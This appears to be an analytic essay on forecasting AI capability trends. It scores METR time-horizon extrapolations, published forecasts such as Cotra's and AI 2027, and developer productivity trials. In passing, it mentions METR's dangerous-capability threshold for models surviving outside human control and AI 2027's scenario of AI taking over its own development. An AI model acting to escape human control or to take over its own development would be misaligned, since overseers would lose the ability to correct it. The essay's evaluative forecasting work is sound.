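The last column uses the paper's formula for converting capability into a time horizon. These estimates start from a single model, and a line fitted to many models might start higher, so the actual shortfall may have been smaller. Still, an error that looks minor on a chart of capability can lead a reader to expect models to do two-hour tasks when they can do five- or ten-hour ones.

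The test also seems to have applied the cutoff date only to the trend line. The capability scores come from a fit to all the benchmark results, including those of later models. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had only the benchmarks that existed then, which had fewer difficult tasks for distinguishing the best models. A stricter backtest would recalculate every score using only the results available at the cutoff.

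### What a longer history would add

A backtest of estimates that span a year needs many separate years. Only three non-overlapping years fit between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and December 2026. An analyst can create more cases by moving the cutoff a month at a time, but most of those cases share the same models and turning points. If a jump in 2024 makes the estimate from one cutoff wrong, it also makes the estimates from adjacent cutoffs wrong.

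Analysts also choose their methods after seeing how the past turned out. Picking the best of six routes makes its error look a little smaller than it will be on new models, and the size of this effect depends on how much the methods differ. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 versions of their approach, and those ranked third to fifteenth differed by only 0.04 points, so choosing the best of those would lower the apparent error by almost nothing through luck. Among the routes Pimpale and colleagues tested, the worst had more than twice the error of the best, and the choice was based on far fewer cases.

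The choice of benchmarks can also make a method look more accurate than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, and their test on new releases included only models with more than 20 scores. Popular benchmarks and heavily tested models are easier to predict than obscure ones. Backtests can also miss benchmarks that are no longer in use. Vals AI has archived SWE-bench Verified, so an analyst who runs a backtest in 2027 on the benchmarks then in use may leave out the 23-point error on that benchmark.

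Even a long and careful backtest covers only changes in training that have already happened. All 38 models in the study by Pimpale and colleagues lacked the kind of reasoning training that o1 introduced, so no split of them could have shown how it would affect scores. A backtest that includes models from 2024 covers that change, but the next change may differ in size and affect different tasks.

A forecaster can instead watch for a change and update the growth rate quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests this on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubles in speed. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change. On the real data, it estimated that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just below the researchers' alarm threshold of 2.

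## Published forecasts scored against later results

Unlike a backtest, a published forecast can't be adjusted afterward to fit the results. Few published AI forecasts give a starting value, a growth rate and a range. Several of those extend to the end of 2026, so their results are still provisional. So far, the forecasts have been too high for some results and too low for others.

### Cotra's 24 hours

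On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which gave slightly under 20 hours for December. She raised her median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

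Opus 4.5 came out 402 days before the end of 2026. Reaching 15 hours by then would require a doubling time of 254 days, 24 hours would require 178 days, and 40 hours would require 134 days. Cotra had therefore given only about a 20% chance to growth as fast as the 131-day doubling time that METR published two weeks later.

She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Her median forecast was that models would reach 12 hours in July, five months later.

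A noisy measurement should move a forecast only part of the way toward the measured value. Her path implied 6.6 hours for the date Opus 4.6 came out, and the measured value was 0.86 doublings higher. The errors from the earlier Opus 4.5 example give a variance of about 0.29 for the path and about 1.06 for the new measurement, including the scatter between models. The new measurement therefore gets a weight of 0.29 / (0.29 + 1.06), or about a fifth, which raises her median from 24 hours to only about 27.

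Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally either, and gave more weight to results on the long tasks. By her count, METR's set had 19 tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she revised her guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

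Her January forecast, which she withdrew, has so far been more accurate than the one that replaced it. If the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, the result is at the top of her January range. Her January median was then too low by a factor of 1.7, and the replacement forecast of 100 hours is too high by a factor of 2.5. This comparison is provisional because a stronger model could still appear before the end of December and the reported figure comes from a new set of tasks.

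### METR's limit for April 2026

METR made a different kind of forecast in November 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within about six months, either by speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold or by surviving on their own outside human control, so it needed to forecast a value that models were unlikely to exceed.

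METR started from a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Each bootstrap sample gave both a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models, so the method accounted for the covariance between them. METR began the extrapolation 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model internally by then. For each future date, it used the horizon that only 2.5% of samples exceeded.

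The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable calculations would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for either danger. These estimates assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

By February, Opus 4.6 came within an hour and a half of the limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, exceeded it with a horizon of at least 16 hours and possibly more than 20. But both are Anthropic models, and METR had fitted the growth rate only to OpenAI's, so GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, is a fairer comparison. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex Hits 6.5-Hour Task Success Horizon per METR Analysis* gives the figure METR first published, but the corrected value is 5.8 hours, less than half the limit. After its May update, METR's page had no horizon for the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest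 model of that spring, so that model can't yet be compared with the limit.

METR also changed its tasks in January, and GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new ones. If the limit had risen by the same proportion, it would have been about 21 hours, and even Mythos Preview may not have exceeded it.

The limit was most useful for the decision METR had to make. It would have misled a reader who applied it to all frontier models, because another developer got close to it within three months.

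### Polls of METR staff and outside experts

In late 2025, a member of METR's staff informally polled colleagues about the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours (12 answers) and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours (10 answers). If their beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is about 22 hours.

One commenter thought the staff's forecast was far above the trend. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the forecast implies a doubling time of about 134 days, while extrapolating the trend from METR's 2025 paper gives a time horizon of only 10 or 11 hours. Weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 131 days, very close to the one the forecast implied.

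Outside experts expected slower growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, in which respondents forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among AI experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 3 among the public.

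On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This record already exceeded the public's median forecast, which was therefore too low, since a record can't fall. The superforecasters would be right only if the record rose by no more than 13% in the remaining seven months.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their forecast that the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies that each doubling after December would take about two and a half years or longer. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, METR's slowest published rate, it would grow from the 1.5 hours that respondents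 were given to eight hours by September 2027.

### Errors in doublings, and two simple rules

If Cotra's forecast is 24 hours and the result is 48, she is 24 hours off. If the result is 12, she is 12 hours off, although both results differ from her forecast by the same factor. It is fairer to measure the error in doublings:

error = log₂(result / forecast)

Both errors are then one doubling. This also lets us compare a forecast in minutes with one in weeks.

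A forecaster's error means little unless it is compared with the errors of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the old trend. If the forecaster can't beat both, the extra work hasn't improved the prediction.

The table uses 40 hours as the provisional result for the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon it uses 7 to 10 hours, because Kwa and colleagues found the 80% horizon to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The three simple rules start from Opus 4.5's horizon of five hours.

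| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Success rate | Predicted horizon | Provisional error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5 hours | 3.0 too low |
| Old trend, doubling every 207 days | 50% | 19 hours | 1.1 too low |
| METR's trend since 2023, every 131 days | 50% | 42 hours | 0.1 too high |
| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% | about 22 hours | 0.9 too low |
| Cotra, January | 50% | 24 hours | 0.7 too low |
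| Cotra, March | 50% | over 100 hours | at least 1.3 too high |
| Experts, April and May | 80% | 3.4 hours | 1.0 to 1.6 too low |
| Superforecasters, April and May | 80% | 3.5 hours | 0.9 to 1.5 too low |

Cotra's January forecast and the staff poll were both slightly more accurate than the old trend. The superforecasters' forecast matched the old trend, which rises from 1.5 hours to 3.5 over the same eight months. METR's newer trend was the most accurate, but nobody could have used it before 29 January, and the 40-hour result is too uncertain for an error of 0.1 to mean much.

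CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their time horizon one to three months earlier than predicted by the old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. The predictions were therefore 0.1 to 0.4 doublings too low.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

A median doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

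If the best horizon is 40 hours, METR's staff score 0.10 on the 16-hour question and 0.50 on the 32-hour one. Their average of 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to both, even though their median beat the old trend.

A range needs a score that rewards both being narrow and being right. The interval score does this:

score = width + (2 / α) × distance from the range to the result

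Here α is the probability left outside the range, and the distance is zero if the result falls inside. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide and leaves 40% of the probability outside, so each doubling beyond the range adds 5 points to her score. If the result is 40 hours, she scores 1.4, while a more cautious forecaster with a range of 10 to 100 hours scores 3.3. If the result is 60 hours, Cotra's score rises to 4.3, which is worse than the cautious forecaster's 3.3.

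Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 80% ranges contain the result 80% of the time, which a single forecast can't show. The best data come from a survey that asked 421 people in late 2024 and early 2025 to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most respondents with AI experience had worked in the field for five years or less, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results, in which Cotra came third.

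| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error of "no change" | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9 points | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 points | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48 points | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 17 points | 77% |

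The median forecast was closer to the result than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only slightly closer on SWE-bench, where it was 7 points too high. On average across the five, 81% of the forecasters' ranges contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on these one-year forecasts as those who expected them later.

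The overall median makes the FrontierMath forecast look more accurate than it was. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 then raised it to about 24%. The median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was around 10% above. The overall median of 40% was probably so close to the result because these errors partly cancelled.

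Respondents' ranges missed most often on a quantity with no upper limit, the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Only 58% of the ranges contained the actual figure of $30.4 billion, and the median forecast was $16 billion. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI was four months old, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to $6.4 billion, they would have predicted about $22 billion. The outdated starting value would then account for nearly half of the error, measured in doublings.

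### Where forecasters expected too much

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI improving very quickly until it takes over its own development. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's figures with what happened in 2025 and finds that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

The pace is the time something took in the scenario divided by the time it actually took. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in about six months, compared with two in the scenario, so the pace was about a third. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

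The lowest grade, 17%, was for the forecast of how much AI speeds up research on AI software. A grader commented on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up was in early 2025. The forecast's starting estimate was too high, so growth since then explains less of the low grade than one might infer from the 17% alone.

In the same data, progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the scenario's forecasting model, but 0.66 times the pace of the path on the project's published chart, which contained an error. A reader in 2025 could only have used the chart, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast, while 1.04 is a better test of the model behind it.

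That typical path steepens in 2026 and reaches an 80% horizon of 120 hours, about three work weeks, by the end of the year. The best result in April was 1.5 hours, so reaching 120 by then would take a doubling every 40 days. If the best models are now at 7 to 10 hours, the forecast is around four doublings too high. A forecast that assumes accelerating growth can therefore be on pace after one year and wrong by a factor of more than ten after the next.

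*AI 2027* had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was also 1.9, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because METR's includes faster progress from any cause, not only from AI. Mowshowitz describes progress as several months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate was also higher than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

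### Many forecasts, few results

Most of the forecasts for the end of 2026 depend on METR's measurements. If the new tasks make every model's measured horizon 55% longer, all the errors in the 50% forecasts shift by 0.63 doublings. A 40-hour horizon would then be about 26 hours on the old tasks, and Cotra's January median would be almost exactly right.

The forecasters also shared their evidence, because they all started from METR's earlier results and trends. For errors that are equally correlated with one another, a standard formula gives the number of independent results they are worth:

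effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.8, five forecasts give only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The survey for 2025 has the same problem on a larger scale. Its respondents gave 684 valid ranges for only five benchmark results, so the 81% is much weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks.

Forecasts made with different methods can also be wrong in the same direction. Pimpale and colleagues fitted trend lines and predicted scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench for January 2026. The survey's median forecasts, for a date a few weeks earlier, were 88% and 62%. Both sets of forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench, so comparing them would not have revealed either error.

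Seven of the AI Futures Project's 15 graded predictions were about computing power. To account for this dependence among predictions, the project averaged them within categories before calculating an overall pace of about 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

### When the test runs out

The best models may exceed what a test can measure before a forecast resolves. METR estimated the longest time horizon its old tasks could measure by using a hypothetical composite agent that did as well on each task as the best model that had tried it. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven faulty tasks. This overstates what one model could do, because the composite combines the luckiest attempts, selected after the fact. METR's limit of 13 hours 25 minutes was therefore beyond the range of the full set of tasks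 when it was published.

A result of "at least 16 hours" is still worth scoring. Each forecast is scored on the total probability it gave to 16 hours or more. METR's staff gave that a 68% chance. Cotra's January range implies about 77% if it follows a bell curve on each side of the median, so she scores slightly better. The result doesn't distinguish 30 hours from 60, so the probability each forecast gave to those specific values doesn't affect its score.

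A forecast may have no clear resolution if the test has too few tasks hard enough to measure newer models. METR's staff put the chance of a clear resolution at only around 60%, because METR had few tasks longer than eight hours. Tests are most likely to run out of hard enough tasks when models improve faster than expected. Cancelling the unresolved forecasts would therefore leave mostly those from periods of slower progress, and make forecasters look less prone to underestimating AI than they are.

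Changes to a test are harder to notice than its ceiling. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the survey year. The RE-Bench result covered only five of seven tasks and one model, Gemini 3 Pro, so a higher score may have gone unrecorded. On FrontierMath, the starting score of about 24% was OpenAI's figure for o3, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, which had measured o3 at nearer 19%. Using Epoch AI's figures for both, the gain was about 22 points rather than 17.

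Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by predicting a ratio. Cotra could have predicted that the best model of December would have 4.8 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, on whatever tasks METR was using by then. If METR tests both models on the new tasks, the errors they share cancel out. The forecaster has to name the old model in advance, and someone has to run it again while it is still available. It also helps to forecast a second measure that is further from its measurement limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about the 80% horizon was still answerable after Mythos Preview had passed the reliable limit for the 50% horizon.

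Hours of solo work may stop being a meaningful measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a one-hour bug fix is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by splitting them up, and its horizon in solo hours would then rise sharply without a matching increase in skill. She doubts this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead. A forecast in solo hours can't simply be rescored in team hours, because the two start to diverge at about the task lengths the newest models have reached.

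People can disagree about whether a predicted event has happened, even when the event sounds clear. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 summary in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the questions that come with a prediction-market price. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price, and only the leading AI system and the superforecasters came close. On those questions, parity may show little more than that both stay near a price anyone could copy.

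## Human trials and workplace records

The growth rates so far come from models working alone on test tasks. Many findings that people rely on are about how humans perform with a model's help, such as whether beginners do better or programmers finish sooner. The trials behind these findings take months and cost too much to repeat for every new model, so readers will often want to update an old result by calculation.

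### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory biology tasks. Some could use language models from mid-2025, and the rest could not. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with AI and five without. About 15 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be clearly more than luck.

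Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on individual tasks 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore have been a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

Multiplying that 1.4 by the growth in the time horizon since mid-2025 gives absurd results. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the horizon grows about 16-fold in the seventeen months to December 2026, so the benefit would become 22-fold. If half of novices can do a task unaided, their success rate with AI would be 1,100%. Starting from the bottom of the interval is just as absurd, because a model that made people less likely to succeed in mid-2025 would make them 12 times as likely to succeed in December 2026.

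Multiplying the logarithm of the benefit doesn't help either, because it raises a benefit above 1 and pushes one below 1 towards zero. The forecast then depends on whether the old models helped or harmed, which the trial couldn't establish.

The calculation lacks a measured link between a model's score and the help people get from it. A novice can fail because the advice was wrong, but also because of clumsy technique, a badly put question or good advice that the novice ignored. A better model mainly prevents the first kind of failure, and its benchmark scores don't show how common that kind is. In its simplest form, the link would be a line:

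log₂(benefit) = a + b × ECI

One trial gives one point, which can't determine b. A second trial with a newer model would give a very uncertain estimate of the slope. Judging by the width of Hong and colleagues' interval, a repeat of the same size could reliably detect a change only if the benefit grew by a factor of about 2.4, from 1.4-fold to 3.4-fold. Testing the old and new models side by side in one trial would at least remove differences in recruits, equipment and teaching. Until someone does that, the trial is evidence about mid-2025 models and doesn't provide an estimate for later ones.

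### METR's developers, tested twice

There is an older result and a newer one for software developers. METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers recorded how long each task took. Because everyone did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers affected the results less than if METR had assigned each person to one condition.

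METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks (METR, February 2026). Ten of the developers had been in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
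| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Applying a benchmark growth rate to the first result would have given a bad forecast of the second. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the time horizon roughly triples in seven months, and tripling a 19% slowdown gives a 57% slowdown. The estimate for the returning developers instead became a speed-up.

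Comparing working speeds makes more sense. Developers with AI worked at 0.84 times their unaided speed in the first trial, and the returning developers worked at 1.22 times theirs in the second, a 1.45-fold improvement. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the range is 1.05 to 2.0, so the improvement was probably real, although the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original group.

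The two developer trials provide a growth rate measured on people, which the biology trial lacks, but the rate is too uncertain to be much use for estimates a year later. If the trials were centred seven months apart and speed kept growing at the same rate for another thirteen months, the returning developers would work 2.4 times as fast with AI as without it in December 2026. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives that estimate a range of 1.3 to 4.4 times.

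### The tasks developers kept back

METR considers the new estimates unreliable for another reason, which the intervals don't cover. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

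In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. AI halves the total time, from 72 hours to 36, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial shows no benefit. METR thinks the real bias was more limited, because the selection seemed to affect a minority of developers and tasks, but it considers the measured speed-up a likely lower bound.

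METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* re-analyses the same data to estimate how large the effect of selection might be. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% after adjusting for the mix of tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose values that favour a high speed-up and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

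It is easier to accept that newer models speed developers up than to accept any particular estimate of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that they do so materially, but the fuller account calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

Repeating the trial in the same way would also underestimate the growth rate. As the tools improve, developers become more reluctant to work without them and withhold more of the tasks where AI helps most, so each new result falls further below the true value than the last.

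METR is considering other trial designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any and let a later team repeat the trial with newer models, but the developers would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would also reduce withholding, but more developers would probably refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more of them to accept the conditions.

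### What staff think AI is worth

Surveys are much cheaper to repeat than trials. The AI Futures Project uses two from Anthropic, in which employees estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The median estimate was 1.25 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the geometric mean was 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. These figures aren't directly comparable, because they are different statistics and the first survey, unlike the second, covered only the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

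The AI Futures Project tracks the speed-up minus one, so that zero means no benefit. That quantity rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The project lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. One of its forecasters, Daniel, uses five months and puts the speed-up at 2 times rather than 4.

According to the project, employees' overestimates wouldn't distort the growth rate much unless they had become larger over time. This holds if people exaggerate the gain itself by a constant factor, but the error doesn't cancel if they exaggerate their working speed. If everyone's stated speed were 15% too high, the true speed-up would have gone from 1.09 to 3.5, and the gain would have doubled in about a month and a half instead of two months. Correcting for the exaggeration would make the estimated growth faster,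 because it removes most of the small starting gain.

There is good reason to suspect that the gains Anthropic's staff reported are overstated. METR found in its first trial that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable, and in its second trial it measured far smaller gains than the staff reported.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey of 101 research staff, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff had put the figure at about 12 times for their company's newest internal model. The models and questions differ, but a sevenfold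 gap is too wide to base an estimate on either number.

In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The result doesn't show how fast models are improving, and a later poll could hardly show a stronger preference.

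Even a perfect measurement of how fast AI does a task wouldn't show how much faster the whole job gets done. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s / k)

When AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Doing that half a hundred times as fast raises the overall speedup to just under 2. A tenfold gain on a benchmark could therefore add very little until models start doing work that people previously had to do themselves. The gain could then be large, so a constant growth rate would not fit either period.

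### OpenAI's records of real work

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover what agents did on real requests. OpenAI published its first detailed figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier used records of researchers' sessions to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. Of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention.

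OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

We can roughly compare these four percentages with METR's growth rate by using the same S-shaped success curve. The odds of success in March were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. That corresponds to a β of 1, for which the odds grow at the same pace as the time horizon. By October, the odds had grown 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If β had stayed at 1, the horizon would have doubled every 142 days based on the shorter tasks, or every 116 days based on the longer ones, close to METR's 131 days.

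The results agree even though the tasks are very different. OpenAI's internal capability index grew at a similar pace. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling of the horizon, that is a doubling about every 111 days.

Anyone updating OpenAI's result to December can use the growth rate from the records, which cover the same kind of work. Extending the odds of success by two months at that rate gives success rates of about 53% on the shorter tasks and 44% on the longer ones, assuming researchers keep giving agents similar work.

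That assumption is doubtful, and OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from a quarter of the total to half, average success would rise from 39% to 52% with no change in the agents. OpenAI's September data showed notable growth in monitoring and technical help, two of the kinds of work that agents do best.

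Changes in what researchers delegate can also hide progress. As researchers come to trust their agents, they may hand over vaguer or harder tasks that would take a person the same time as earlier ones. The agents could then improve while their success rate stayed flat. OpenAI says researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, so both effects are probably present. We can't tell from the overall rates which is larger.

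The agents' running time also rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day between May and October, according to Infobae and the Russian report. Some of the increase came from running more agents at once, but if agents also spent longer on each task, part of the higher success rate is due to a larger computing budget.

### A gap of 33 or 41 times

Naam draws a much less favourable conclusion from the same records. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with the 80% horizon that their ECI scores imply. He puts the real figure for OpenAI at 16 minutes, while the ECI estimate is roughly nine hours, or 33 times as long. For Google, he puts it at around nine minutes, while the ECI estimate is roughly six hours, or 41 times as long.

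Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for tool failures. The comparison uses his nine-minute figure for Google without a similar adjustment, so the two ratios don't show that Google's agents do worse at real work than OpenAI's.

With a gap this large, an ECI estimate of a nine-hour 80% horizon doesn't imply that OpenAI's researchers could hand over a day's work and get a good result four times out of five. The estimates can still give a usable growth rate if the gap stays the same size, because a constant 33-fold gap is equivalent to a fixed delay of about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. But Naam says the gap is widening quickly, which would make the growth rate unusable.

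Several things could produce a large but constant gap. The ECI estimates may be too high, since nobody has measured an 80% horizon of nine hours on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon predicted for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's version of the index was 1.8 times the measured one. If the ECI estimates are too high by the same factor, correcting them would reduce the two gaps from 33 and 41 times to 18 and 23 times.

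Part of the gap also comes from METR's use of newcomers' times, since people who know the code can be far quicker. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of up to ten but points out that his gaps are much larger. Dividing 18 and 23 by ten leaves about two, so the two corrections together could account for most of the difference. This calculation uses the full factor of ten and assumes that OpenAI's classifier estimated times for people who knew the work. If it estimated times for skilled newcomers, the correction would be much smaller.

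Unclear tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests fail whatever their length, because the researcher asked for something ambiguous or a tool was broken. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. With a β of 1, this cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

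Naam tried to remove this effect from OpenAI's figure, so subtracting it again would count it twice. The effect may still explain why Google's figure is lower. Real work may also be harder in ways that estimates of its length don't capture. Understanding AI notes that workplace tasks often depend on other people and other tasks, and have goals that change along the way.

### Is the gap getting wider?

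The share of unclear requests and the advantage of knowing the code do not widen the gap if they stay the same. Naam's case for a widening gap therefore needs evidence from more than one period. Google has published figures for only one, so the case depends on OpenAI's. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

The evidence from the November success rates is mixed. The table is based on a separate success curve for each month. Each fit uses the middle of each range of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and lets β change.

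| Horizon in OpenAI's records | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Growth expected from a 131-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |

The gap hardly changed at a 50% success rate but more than doubled at 80%. Both results come from the same four percentages, and they differ because the October curve is flatter. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve shows little improvement when it is extended down to tasks of a few minutes.

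The 80% horizon is fragile because it lies far below the range of the data. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would have put their 80% horizon at 28 minutes instead of 16, making them look much more reliable despite the slightly worse result. Checking the claim properly requires success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes and the number of tasks behind each rate.

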